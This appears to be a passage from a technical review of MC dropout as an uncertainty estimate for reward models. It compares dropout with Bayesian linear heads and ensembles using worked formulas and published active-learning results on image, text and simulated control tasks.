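Dropout before a linear output is the simplest case, and it shows most clearly what the spread responds to. Write $c_j = w_j(z_{A,j}-z_{B,j})$ for the contribution of unit *j* to the reward difference. With a shared mask, the mean difference is the sum of these contributions, and the last-layer variance formula becomes

$$\text{Var}(d)=\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j c_j^2$$

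Here are two pairs at a dropout rate of 0.1:

| Pair | Contributions | Mean difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear favourite | 2, −1, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 | 0.76 |
| Near tie | 0.1, −0.1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The spread of the reward difference is 16 times larger for the pair with a clear favourite. The spread of the preference probability is also larger for that pair, with a standard deviation of 0.15 compared with 0.01 for the other. In 9% of the masks, dropout removes the contribution of 2 and keeps the −1, so the favourite gets the lower reward.

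The pairs that look most uncertain are the ones that differ strongly on features the model already weights heavily. This might be the right ranking, for example if the weight behind the contribution of 2 was learned from only a few labels and should therefore be uncertain. But the formula doesn't include how many labels there are or which pairs people have already judged. Labels affect the spread only by changing the weights (and the features, if the rest of the network is also training).

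A label that confirms the model's prediction can even increase the spread, making the model look slightly less certain. Suppose a person labels the first pair and picks the answer the model favours. If the answers differ equally on the three features that matter, a training step on this label raises all three contributions by the same amount, say 0.1. They become 2.1, −0.9 and 0.6, and the standard deviation rises from 0.76 to 0.79.

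There is a force in the other direction, which is probably the best argument for expecting the spread to be informative at all. Dropout training minimises the loss averaged over masks. For a small spread, the average loss on a labelled pair is approximately

$$L(\bar d)+\tfrac12\,\bar p(1-\bar p)\,\text{Var}(d)$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean difference and $\bar p=\sigma(\bar d)$. The second term is a direct penalty on the spread, and it applies only to pairs in the training data. A network can reduce the penalty without changing its predictions by spreading a contribution over many units. One unit contributing 2 gives a standard deviation of 0.67, while 100 units contributing 0.02 each give 0.07. So a network that can adapt its features has a reason to build redundancy for the kinds of pairs it trains on, and no such reason for other kinds. How strong this effect is depends on the network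 and the training, and the formula alone can't tell us.

### How a Bayesian linear head differs

The last layer is also the one place where a much more faithful Bayesian calculation is cheap. *RewardUQ* includes a method that keeps the language model fixed, puts a normal prior on the weights of a linear head, and approximates the posterior by a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights. This is called a Laplace approximation. The uncertainty of an answer with features *z* is

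$$u(z)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}\qquad\text{with}\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{labelled pairs}}(z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the features of the preferred and the rejected answer, and λ is now the precision of the prior. For a comparison, put the feature difference $z_A-z_B$ in place of *z*. The exact Laplace formula gives more weight to labelled pairs that the model considers close to even. *RewardUQ* leaves those weights out, as earlier work did, because they change whenever the model does and the whole sum would need recomputing after each update.

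Every labelled pair adds to *H* in the direction in which its two answers differ, which reduces the head's variance for new pairs that differ in the same direction. Suppose the answers in each labelled pair differ on exactly one feature, by one unit, and λ is 1. After *n* labels on a feature, the head's standard deviation for a new pair that differs by one unit on that feature is 1/√(*n*+1).

In the same setting, the model predicts even odds whenever a dropout mask removes the feature, whatever the feature's weight, so training can only fit the passes in which the feature is present. If 80% of people prefer answers with the feature, training sets the reward difference in those passes to ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The table assumes very slight weight decay and a dropout rate of 0.1, so the difference is 1.39 under 90% of the masks and 0 under the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 0.42.

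| Feature on which the answers differ | Labels | Share preferring it | Dropout spread | Bayesian head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 10,000 | 80% | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Uses an analogy | 10 | 80% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Contains a joke | 10 | 60% | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Written in verse | 0 | unknown | 0 | 1 |

The head would rank verse first for questions to humans and sources last. Dropout would rank verse last, because no label has tested that feature, so slight weight decay shrinks its weight to zero, and a contribution of zero has no spread. Dropout would also give sources the same priority after 10,000 labels as analogies after ten.

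In this simplified version, the Bayesian head's spread depends only on which pairs people judged, not on their answers. The dropout spread depends on how strongly people agreed, regardless of how many answered. For choosing queries, the number of labels is more useful than the strength of agreement.

Real features overlap much more than these do, and a fixed language model may have no feature for verse at all. Without one, the Bayesian head's uncertainty wouldn't rise on verse either. The comparison also favors the Bayesian head by keeping the features fixed, which removes the redundancy effect that might help dropout when all layers are trained.

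### Does the spread shrink as labels accumulate?

The table's first two rows illustrate Ian Osband's 2016 objection that the dropout spread doesn't have to shrink with more data. A posterior normally narrows as data accumulates, so this looks like a basic failure. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) summarises a version of the objection that Osband and two co-authors published in 2018. Copying every example in a dataset leaves the dropout predictions unchanged, and in linear models the uncertainty doesn't fall as the dataset grows, if the dropout rate and weight decay stay the same.

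The training objective above averages the loss over examples, so ten copies of each example give the same average and the same best weights in a network of any depth. The stronger claim, about new data, is a result for linear models. In a deep network, new examples can change the features and therefore the spread.

Copying is an imperfect test because a true duplicate adds no information. Ten different people answering the same question do provide more information than one, but if their answers split in the same proportions as before, the average loss doesn't change.

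One reply is that the formula for λ requires weight decay to fall as the dataset grows, as Foong and colleagues note in a footnote. Reducing it this way restores the match with the theory, but it doesn't help in the example. Weight decay holds the weight for citing sources slightly below its best-fitting value. Relaxing it lets the weight grow, so the spread rises towards 0.42 as labels accumulate. Stronger weight decay is no better. It shrinks the weights of rarely labelled features most, because few labels counteract it, and this makes the model look most certain where it has the least data.

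A more serious reply is to adjust the dropout rate. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) warns that the rate effectively fixes dropout uncertainty in advance, and suggests fitting it like any other parameter. Researchers often tune it for accuracy instead. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports a grid search in which accuracy peaked at dropout rates between 8% and 18%, and settles on 12.5%. With the weights held fixed, the last-layer formula gives a standard deviation 1.6 times larger at 18% than at 8%, so tuning for accuracy only loosely determines the size of the spread.

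Other researchers learn the dropout rate during training. *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions* (2023), which studies particle accelerator equipment, uses a loss that divides each squared error by the predicted variance and penalizes large variances. The best rate is therefore one that makes the spread match the errors. This method needs a correct value for every example, which reward models don't have.

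Concrete Dropout (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) avoids that requirement. It replaces the on-or-off masks with a smooth approximation, so ordinary gradient training can adjust the dropout rate as part of the variational objective. The KL term in that objective includes a bonus for varied masks. This bonus is constant when the rate is fixed and can be ignored, but when the rate is adjustable, it keeps training from turning dropout off. The bonus stays the same size as labels accumulate, while the total loss from removing useful units grows. In the example, removing the feature for sources raises the average loss per label from 0.50 to 0.69. A learned rate should therefore fall with more labels, which answers Osband's objection about the overall size of the spread.

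It doesn't necessarily improve the choice of queries. If all the units in the last layer share one rate, lowering it doesn't change the ranking, so sources and analogies would still tie. A separate learned rate for each unit could break the tie, because the rate for sources would fall much further than the rate for analogies. Verse would still have a spread of zero, because dropout can't vary a contribution that is already zero.

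### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Foong and colleagues also proved a limit on where the spread can be large. If the training data form two separate clusters, a sensible model would be less confident in the gap between them than inside either one. MC dropout can't produce this pattern in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), as long as dropout doesn't apply to the inputs.

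The proof uses the last-layer variance formula for a single score, which is a sum of squared activations $z_j^2$ with positive coefficients. In a network with one hidden layer, each activation is a linear function of the input with negative values set to zero. Its square is convex, meaning that between any two points on its graph, it never rises above the straight line joining them. A sum of convex functions with positive coefficients is also convex, so the variance anywhere between two inputs is at most the larger of its values at those inputs.

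For example, a network with two hidden units that output max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), both with weight 1, has a variance of 0.11*x*² at a dropout rate of 0.1. If the data lie around −1 and 1, the variance is 0.11 at those points and zero halfway between them. Neither better training nor a different prior or weight decay can fix this, because no setting of the weights makes the variance higher in the middle than at both −1 and 1.

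Exact Bayesian inference doesn't share this problem in the paper's test, which used a two-dimensional dataset with two clusters. Two reference methods that closely approximate exact inference were clearly more uncertain in the gap between the clusters than near the data. Dropout, in a network with 50 hidden units, was as confident in the gap as at the clusters.

This proof covers only one hidden layer. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, some dropout network can match any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired. Their result doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network, and in their experiments it didn't. Dropout was often overconfident by a factor of about ten between the clusters, and adding layers didn't help.

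The deep result fails if dropout also applies to the inputs, as Gal and Ghahramani's derivation requires. Foong and colleagues give a counterexample at any depth, in which the variance can't be small at both of two inputs whose predictions differ a lot. The usual shortcut of not applying dropout to the inputs avoids this limitation.

To test how this affects the choice of queries, they used a dataset about the condition of ship engines, with 14 input features and 11,934 examples. They started with 5 random examples and added 50 more one at a time, always choosing the one with the highest variance. The table gives the error on held-out data, scaled so that always predicting the average scores about 1. The Gaussian process is the limit of an infinitely wide network and stands in for exact inference.

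| Hidden layers | Dropout, chosen | Dropout, random | Gaussian process, chosen | Gaussian process, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

With one hidden layer, choosing by dropout variance tripled the error compared with random selection. With more layers it made little difference, except with three, where it reduced the error by about 10%. The Gaussian process cut its own error by about two thirds or more at every depth, so choosing well could make a large difference.

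The researchers picked this dataset because they had already seen selection fail on it, so it shows how selection can fail but doesn't measure how often it does. Dropout missed many clusters because its uncertainty stayed high at clusters it had already sampled heavily. This behavior is much closer to Osband's objection than to the convexity proof.

If a reward model has dropout only before the last layer, its variance is convex in the features that the language model computes. Those features are a complicated function of the text, so the convexity result doesn't carry over to the text itself, which makes it less damaging. The variance of the Bayesian linear head is also convex in its features, as Foong and colleagues note for exact Bayesian linear regression. Missing uncertainty between clusters is therefore no reason to prefer the Bayesian head to last-layer dropout. The label counts in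 the earlier table are a much better reason to prefer it.

### Is it Bayesian at all?

Two other papers question the variational argument itself. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) concludes that the objective is undefined because of the KL divergence between the mask distribution and the prior. This divergence is defined only if the mask distribution gives zero probability to anything that has zero probability under the prior. A normal prior spreads its probability smoothly over all possible weights, so any single setting of the weights has probability zero. The mask distribution puts all its probability on a finite number of such settings.

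Gal and Ghahramani acknowledged this difficulty in their appendix, where they replace each point with a very narrow normal distribution and note that the KL divergence goes to infinity as the width shrinks to zero. They answered that a computer can't represent an infinitely small width anyway. At a width of 10⁻³³, the logarithm that causes the problem is −76, which is a constant, so training can ignore it.

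Hron and colleagues made this repair rigorous. They subtracted a term that grows to infinity but doesn't depend on the weights, and proved that the remainder converges to a limit, which they call the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients are the same as those of Gal and Ghahramani's objective, so dropout training is unchanged. These results concern distributions over weights and apply to networks of any depth.

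The repair weakens the guarantee. An ordinary KL divergence of zero means that the approximation is perfect, but the quasi-KL divergence has no such zero point. The authors leave open whether minimising it gives a sensible approximation to the posterior. They also suggest that it explains why researchers using dropout usually have to search for the prior's settings by checking performance on held-out data, whereas in proper variational inference the objective can help choose them.

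They illustrate what this kind of approximation can lose with a two-dimensional normal distribution that has a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in the other. They approximate it with a distribution confined to a line. Minimizing the quasi-KL divergence places the line along the direction of largest variance and reproduces the variance of 4 correctly, but leaves no variance in the other direction.

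The same paper more harshly criticizes a different method, the Gaussian dropout of *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015), which multiplies units by random noise instead of switching them off. The prior used with it generally produces no valid posterior, a problem Hron and colleagues consider largely impossible to fix. The problem doesn't affect ordinary on-or-off dropout with a Gaussian prior.

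Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue fairly firmly in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that it is not. They fitted a linear model with ten weights to data from a known function, so they could calculate the exact posterior. In their version of dropout, a mask switches individual weights on or off, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models. None of these was the true model, so dropout gave the true model a probability of zero. The KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite for dropout, and between 0.8 and 4.2 for five approximations based on normal distributions.

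These particular results are less serious than they sound, because they apply to any finite set of models. Even an ensemble of 20 separately trained networks almost certainly misses the exact truth and has infinite KL divergence from a smooth posterior. For choosing comparisons, all that matters is whether the predictions vary by a sensible amount, and neither result shows whether they do.

Le Folgoc and colleagues make another, more worrying argument. Dropout produces all its possible models by setting some entries of one weight vector to zero, so the models' positions come from the method and don't reflect which alternatives the data leave open. The mask probabilities don't depend on the data either. They interpret dropout as a model with an extra on-or-off variable for each weight. Training fits the weights but keeps drawing the on-or-off variables from their prior. The argument also applies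 to deep networks, although they tested it numerically on a linear model.

In the example of citing sources, after 100 labels that split 80 to 20, the data are more than 200 million times as likely under the model with the feature as under the one without it. A Bayesian who initially gave the model without the feature a 10% chance would have practically ruled it out. MC dropout still draws 10% of its predictions from that model, and all of the spread comes from including them.

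## Tests on supervised tasks where the true answer is known

A poor approximation to a Bayesian posterior might still help researchers choose good questions. Ordinary classification tasks are convenient for testing this because researchers already have the correct label for every image or text. They can measure a model's errors directly and simulate labelling by hiding the labels and revealing only those for the examples selected by a given rule.

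### Choosing images to label

Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, tested whether dropout could reduce the number of labels needed on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They started with 20 labelled images, two of each digit, and trained a small convolutional network (the standard design for images at the time). They then added the ten images ranked highest by the rule being tested, retrained from scratch, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows how many images each rule needed to reach a given error rate.

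| Selection rule | 10% error | 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio (one minus the probability of the likeliest digit) | 120 | 295 |
| Information gain | 145 | 335 |
| Predictive entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Standard deviation across masks, averaged over digits | 230 | 695 |
| Random | 255 | 835 |

This experiment measures usefulness, and the savings are large. Information gain needed 60% fewer labels than random selection to reach 5% error.

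The plain standard deviation, the most literal version of the dropout spread, saved only 17%. One possible reason is that it doesn't give extra weight to disagreement about unlikely digits. Information gain does, because with many classes it is roughly half the sum of each class's variance divided by its average probability. With only two outcomes the two rules are much more similar, so this weak result may not carry over to comparisons.

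Gal and colleagues also ran three of the rules with dropout turned off at prediction time, and accuracy was lower throughout. They concluded that the uncertainty from the masks explained the difference, but turning dropout off also stopped them from averaging the test predictions over masks. Information gain is zero for every image when there is only one prediction, so that rule could not rank them.

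*Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) reports a similar experiment on MNIST that added one image at a time. Information gain with dropout needed 209 labels to reach 5% error, while a newer method called DIAL needed 169.

Gal and colleagues' second task was closer to reward modelling because it had two possible answers and used a pretrained network. They fine-tuned the network to recognise melanoma in a set of 900 skin images. Choosing images by information gain improved the model faster than choosing them at random on both test splits. The variation ratio, which had performed best on MNIST, gave every image the same value, so it couldn't rank them.

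After four rounds of selection, the model did better than one trained on the whole pool. Gal and colleagues suggest that selecting by information gain avoided near-identical images with conflicting labels. That would be useful with human judges, but two test sets of 200 images are weak evidence for it.

### Ensembles against dropout for selection

Beluch, Genewein and colleagues, in *The power of ensembles for active learning in image classification* (2018), compared five separately trained networks with 25 dropout masks of one network. They also included a single ordinary network that chose images by predictive entropy. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos in ten classes, these are the labels each method needed to reach 85% accuracy, averaged over five runs:

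| Method | Chosen images | Random images | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 7,053 | 9,613 | 27% |
| MC dropout | 9,888 | 13,248 | 25% |
| Single network | 9,959 | 13,300 | 25% |

The ensemble needed 29% fewer images than dropout when the models chose them and 27% fewer when they were picked at random, so most of its lead at this accuracy seems to come from making better predictions rather than choosing better images. At 80% accuracy, the ensemble's selection helped more, reducing the number of images needed by 22%, compared with 16% for dropout.

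Another of their experiments points the other way, suggesting that the choice of images mattered most. They trained a dropout network on the images that the ensemble had chosen, and it did almost as well as the ensemble. An ensemble trained on the images that dropout had chosen did only slightly better than dropout. However, they ran this test on a smaller network than the one in the table. It seems safe to conclude that ensembles choose at least as well as dropout, but the size of the advantage is unclear.

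On the harder photos, running 25 dropout masks gave no clear benefit over one ordinary prediction from a single network. The single network needed almost the same number of labels as dropout to reach 85% accuracy, and fewer to reach 87.5% (12,453 against 13,388). Dropout had done better on MNIST, where it raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points over random selection, compared with 2.9 for the single network.

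Beluch and colleagues then changed the ensemble step by step to find out what dropout lacked. Giving all five members the same initial weights hurt performance significantly. Shrinking each member to the number of units active under a typical mask lowered the ensemble's performance to about dropout's level. Training the members on the images in the same order made almost no difference. Dropout with more masks still did worse than an ensemble of three.

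The ensemble was better calibrated when labels were scarce, which is when active learning matters most, and the gap nearly disappeared as labels accumulated.

### Neglected classes

Pop and Fulop (2018), in *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning*, reproduced the reduction in labels needed on MNIST, but found that the training set chosen using dropout had many examples of some digits and few of others. Average accuracy doesn't show this imbalance, which was most extreme among the first 100 images.

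Selecting some digits more often would be sensible if those digits were harder to recognise. To check, they trained a network on all 60,000 training images and ranked the test images by its uncertainty. The digits that dropout had selected more often were not especially uncertain, and the extra examples didn't make the final models noticeably better at recognising them.

This resembles the earlier example of answers in verse, where dropout's predictions had no spread on a feature that the labels had not covered. Here every digit started with two labels, so the neglect was only partial.

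Pop and Fulop trained three dropout networks from different random starting weights and pooled their masks. This improved accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The pooled version also beat an ensemble of three networks without masks and was better calibrated. Dropout may therefore be more useful as an addition to a small ensemble than as a replacement for one.

Pop and Fulop also tested the networks on pictures of letters, which none of the networks had been trained on. The pooled version was less uncertain about these pictures than a single dropout network was. Pop and Fulop took this as a sign that it had learned more general features. For choosing queries, the lower uncertainty looks more like a fault, because a model should be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs.

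### Calibration when the data shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on increasingly distorted versions. They blurred images or added noise, and replaced some of the categories in data on online ad clicks with random ones. The table gives the expected calibration error across all the distorted versions. The upper quartile shows each method's error when its calibration was relatively bad.

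| Dataset | Plain network | Dropout in all layers | Dropout before last layer | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.034 | 0.136 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.174 | 0.292 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.109 | 0.123 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.085 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
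| Ad clicks, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.136 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, dropout in all layers did about as well as the ensemble at the median but much worse at the upper quartile. On ad clicks, the only one of these tasks with two outcomes, dropout was the best calibrated of the four methods.

Better calibration didn't always mean better predictions. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes, the predicted probabilities from full dropout had a median squared error of 0.754, worse than 0.733 for the plain network and 0.667 for the ensemble.

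Shin and colleagues and *RewardUQ* used last-layer dropout for rewards, and its results on supervised tasks are mixed. It gave no improvement on CIFAR-10 or, at the median, on ad clicks. Ovadia and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network to sort newsgroup posts by topic, and last-layer dropout made more confident mistakes than the plain network, especially on text from a completely different source. They state that it was also worse than the plain network on shifted images, but their ImageNet figures show it doing somewhat better.

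### Why separately trained networks differ more

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training data about equally well. Training from a new random start usually produces a different setting, with different mistakes. The masks of a dropout network, however, are all variations on a single setting.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how often a sampled network and the original gave different labels to the same image. They divided this by the sampled network's error rate, because a network can disagree more just by being wrong more often. Separately trained networks achieved a better combination of accuracy and disagreement than dropout or any of three other ways of sampling near one solution. The gap was larger on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

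This experiment measures diversity, not reliability in any of the three senses. Some diversity is necessary, but diverse models can still disagree most on inputs where their errors are small.

Reward models may get less of this benefit, because ensemble members usually start from the same pretrained language model. Fort and colleagues found that random starting weights created more diversity than random data order. Yet *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026), which tests uncertainty methods on language models among others, uses an ensemble baseline of three models trained with different data orders. Gleave and Irving's reward models at least had new random final layers. Ensembles of fine-tuned models therefore probably perform worse than results for ensembles trained entirely from scratch suggest.

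### Would one label inform another?

All the tests so far have scored predictions one input at a time. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses two coins to show what this misses. One coin is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which side. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the next flip, but one flip of the second coin reveals all its later flips, while a flip of the fair coin reveals nothing about later ones. Only a joint prediction, which gives a probability to each combination of outcomes, can distinguish the two coins.

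The same is true of comparisons. Suppose a reward model predicts two comparisons, each between a reply with a joke and one without. Half the masks give the joke a 0.9 chance of winning in both, and the other half give it 0.1 in both. If a person picks the joke in the first comparison, Bayes' rule raises its predicted chance in the second from 0.5 to 0.82. If instead each group of masks were split evenly between 0.9 and 0.1 in the second comparison, the same answer would leave the second prediction at 0.5.

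Each comparison's variance and information gain are the same whether or not its label would also settle other comparisons. A label that settles others is more useful, and asking people about those comparisons at the same time is partly redundant. *BatchBALD* (2019) reports that choosing images by information gain with dropout performed substantially worse on MNIST as the number chosen at once rose from 1 to 40.

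Dropout can produce joint predictions only if every comparison in the pool uses the same set of masks. If each comparison gets fresh masks, the predictions all look unrelated.

Osband and colleagues used random neural networks to generate artificial two-class problems. They trained each method on between 1 and 1,000 examples, then scored its predictions on thousands of new inputs, both one at a time and jointly for ten. The score is the KL divergence from the true probabilities, so lower is better.

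| Method | One input | Ten inputs together |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| MC dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |

Dropout and an ordinary ensemble hardly improved on a single network, which treats all ten answers as unrelated. An ensemble that adds a fixed random function, called a prior function, to each member's output did much better. Training makes the members agree where there are data, but the random functions keep them different elsewhere.

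To test whether this affects decisions, they gave each method 1,000 options and let it learn by choosing one at a time and observing the outcome. Methods with good joint predictions lost much less reward to poor choices, but the quality of single predictions was not significantly related to the losses. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same link between joint predictions and decisions.

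This tests usefulness for finding good options, not for saving labels. The artificial problems used for the scores also had only two input features, so a method could do much better or worse on text. Still, the results are a reason not to treat an ordinary ensemble as the ideal for dropout to match. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a model less than twice the size of a single network made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks.

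### Fine-tuned transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks trained from scratch. Reward models are usually fine-tuned transformers, and dropout has performed less well in recent tests on transformers.

*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) compares several methods on image transformers. The outlier score below is the percent chance that a method ranks an unfamiliar kind of image as more suspicious than an ordinary one. Random guessing would score 50.

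| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet outlier score | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 80.67 | 84.40 | 92.15 | 85.46 |
| Full ensemble | 82.19 | 85.48 | 93.52 | 86.08 |
| Ensemble of LoRA adapters | 80.68 | 84.24 | 92.14 | 85.77 |
| MC dropout | 80.30 | 83.70 | 92.04 | 84.74 |

Dropout is last of these four in every column, but always by a small margin. Its calibration error on ImageNet was also slightly higher, at 0.02 compared with 0.01 for the others. The ensemble of adapters, which share one underlying model, performed almost the same as a single model. Much of the advantage of ensembles seems to depend on using fully separate networks, which require more compute.

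Of these tests, the one closest to a reward model is in *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews. A low-compute ensemble of three separate classifiers on a shared BERT had the best overall results, with 93% accuracy against 92.55% for dropout. Dropout improved only the detection of unfamiliar text.

*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports larger drops in accuracy. Dropout on fine-tuned image transformers was often less accurate than a single model. In one task with only about 200 training steps, its accuracy averaged 26% and varied widely between runs. The researchers conclude that dropout doesn't suit pretrained transformers.

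That conclusion may be too broad. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) points out that most earlier work covers few model families and doesn't separate the effects of applying dropout in different parts of the network. Some of the poor results could come from applying dropout in the wrong parts.

Two other recent papers compare the methods outside this setting. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), on models that label each pixel of an image, reports that dropout marks large regions as somewhat uncertain instead of pinpointing the errors. This is a weakness in ranking, and more dropout masks are unlikely to fix it, because the benefit levelled off after about 20 to 30. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison of four methods, including dropout, in which ensembles were best at separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

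On current evidence, dropout on a transformer is roughly as good as a single ordinary prediction, and sometimes worse. But the transformer results above cover accuracy, calibration and outlier detection, not the number of labels saved.

### What carries over to reward models

The difference between dropout masks and separate networks should carry over to reward models, because it comes from how the models are trained, not what they predict. The label savings on MNIST are much less likely to carry over. A digit's label has ten possible values and can provide up to 2.3 nats of information, while a comparison has two possible answers and can provide at most 0.69 nats.

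Comparisons can also share items. Four answers to one prompt make six pairs, and if people prefer A to B and B to C, they probably prefer A to C. Joint predictions therefore probably matter more for reward models than for image classifiers. It is also harder to notice when dropout neglects some kinds of data. Pop and Fulop could count how often dropout chose each digit, but preference data has no fixed list of classes.

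Noise in human answers further reduces the information in each label. If people choose the better answer only 80% of the time, a comparison that would otherwise decide between two equally likely hypotheses with opposite predictions provides 0.19 nats of information instead of 0.69. Noise also changes which rules for choosing queries work. Predictive entropy did almost as well as information gain on MNIST because almost every image has one clear answer, so high entropy nearly always means that the model hasn't learned it. With human preferences, high entropy may just mean that people disagree.

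The image experiments also used a fixed pool, whereas a reward model's inputs change as the policy (the agent or language model trained on its scores) improves. Ovadia and colleagues' distortions only partly reproduce this change, because blur and noise don't depend on the classifier's weaknesses. A policy trained to get high scores moves towards whatever the reward model overrates. If the predictions under every dropout mask share the same error there, their spread will stay small just as the policy begins to exploit that error.

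## Experiments in simulated control tasks

Simulated control tasks let researchers test dropout on comparisons, the kind of data reward models learn from. Researchers can use the simulator's true reward function to label any number of comparisons and to measure how well a policy trained on the learned reward performs.

### Early tests with ensembles

In the first experiments of this kind, Christiano and colleagues used ensembles to choose which comparisons to ask humans about. They trained agents with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment. That saving comes mainly from learning a reward function instead of asking about every step, so it isn't evidence for their selection rule. The rule also made performance worse in some tasks.

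*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with several simulated teachers. One always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. The others choose at random according to Bradley-Terry probabilities, give the wrong answer 10% of the time, skip pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour, call close pairs ties, or give more weight to the end of a clip.

They compared selection rules on a four-legged robot learning to walk, with ten training runs per rule. Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement, or by the predictive entropy of a single network, produced better policies than choosing at random. Choosing pairs to cover as many different behaviours as possible didn't help. The uncertainty-based rules did better even with the teacher who can call ties, although more of the pairs they chose were called ties.

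*B-Pref* didn't test dropout, but Lee and colleagues suggested Bayesian methods as a next step and cited Gal and Ghahramani. Because a single network did well, dropout should have to beat selection based on one ordinary prediction as well as random selection.

### Dropout against an ensemble of seven networks

Shin and colleagues compared dropout directly with an ensemble. They worked offline, so the reward model and the policy both learned from a fixed set of recorded movements. They followed the usual active learning loop, starting with 5 random pairs of short recorded movements for the mazes and adding one chosen pair each round, or starting with 50 and adding ten for a running robot. The simulator always labeled the movement with the higher true reward as the preferred one, so the labels contained no errors.

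After several rounds (5 for the smaller maze, 15 for the running robot), they used the reward model to label every recorded step with a reward, then trained a policy on the labeled recordings. The main experiments used advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to higher rewards than expected.

The ensemble had seven networks with different random starting weights. The dropout version had one network with dropout in its last layer and 30 masks. Each version chose pairs either by vote disagreement or by information gain, and a baseline chose pairs at random. No baseline chose pairs with a single ordinary network.

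The table gives the results for the five tasks in the main comparison, averaged over three runs. A policy trained on the true reward scores 100 and random actions score 0. The "trivial reward" column puts Shin and colleagues' raw scores on the same scale. It shows the better of two policies, one trained with a reward of zero at every step and the other with a constant reward.

| Task | Trivial reward | Random pairs | Ensemble, votes | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, votes | Dropout, information gain |
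|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze (small maze) | 13 | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Maze2D-Medium (larger maze) | −11 | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| HalfCheetah-Random (running robot) | 80 | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Flow-Merge (motorway traffic) | −73 | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen-Complete (robot arm) | 75 | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

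Dropout did worse than random pairs in nine of its ten results. The exception was vote disagreement in the small maze.

Shin and colleagues conclude that ensemble disagreement beat random pairs on all five tasks, but the table supports this for only four. On Flow-Merge, random pairs scored 110.1 and ensemble disagreement scored 89.0. They also write that random pairs did best on that task.

They also ran 11 other tasks, for a total of 16. Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement beat choosing them at random on 14 of the 16. Choosing by dropout disagreement beat random choice on 4, tied on 1 and lost on 11.

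### Which tasks can test a reward model

These counts overstate the evidence because many of the tasks barely depend on the reward. On 6 of the 16, a policy trained with a zero or constant reward did at least as well as one trained with the true reward. When all rewards are zero, AWR imitates the recordings, so it still learns good behaviour if the recordings show it.

Shin and colleagues found this themselves and chose the five main tasks because trivial rewards did noticeably worse on them. Their cut-off was a loss of 20% of the gap between the true reward and the worst alternative. An earlier workshop paper, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, used 25%. The loss was 20.0% on HalfCheetah-Random and 25.0% on Kitchen-Complete, so both were borderline.

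A reward model has little room to improve scores in the borderline tasks. In HalfCheetah-Random, a trivial reward of zero everywhere already scores 80, so dropout disagreement's 84.4 is only slightly better. In Kitchen-Complete, both dropout methods scored below the trivial reward. The two mazes and the traffic task are much better tests.

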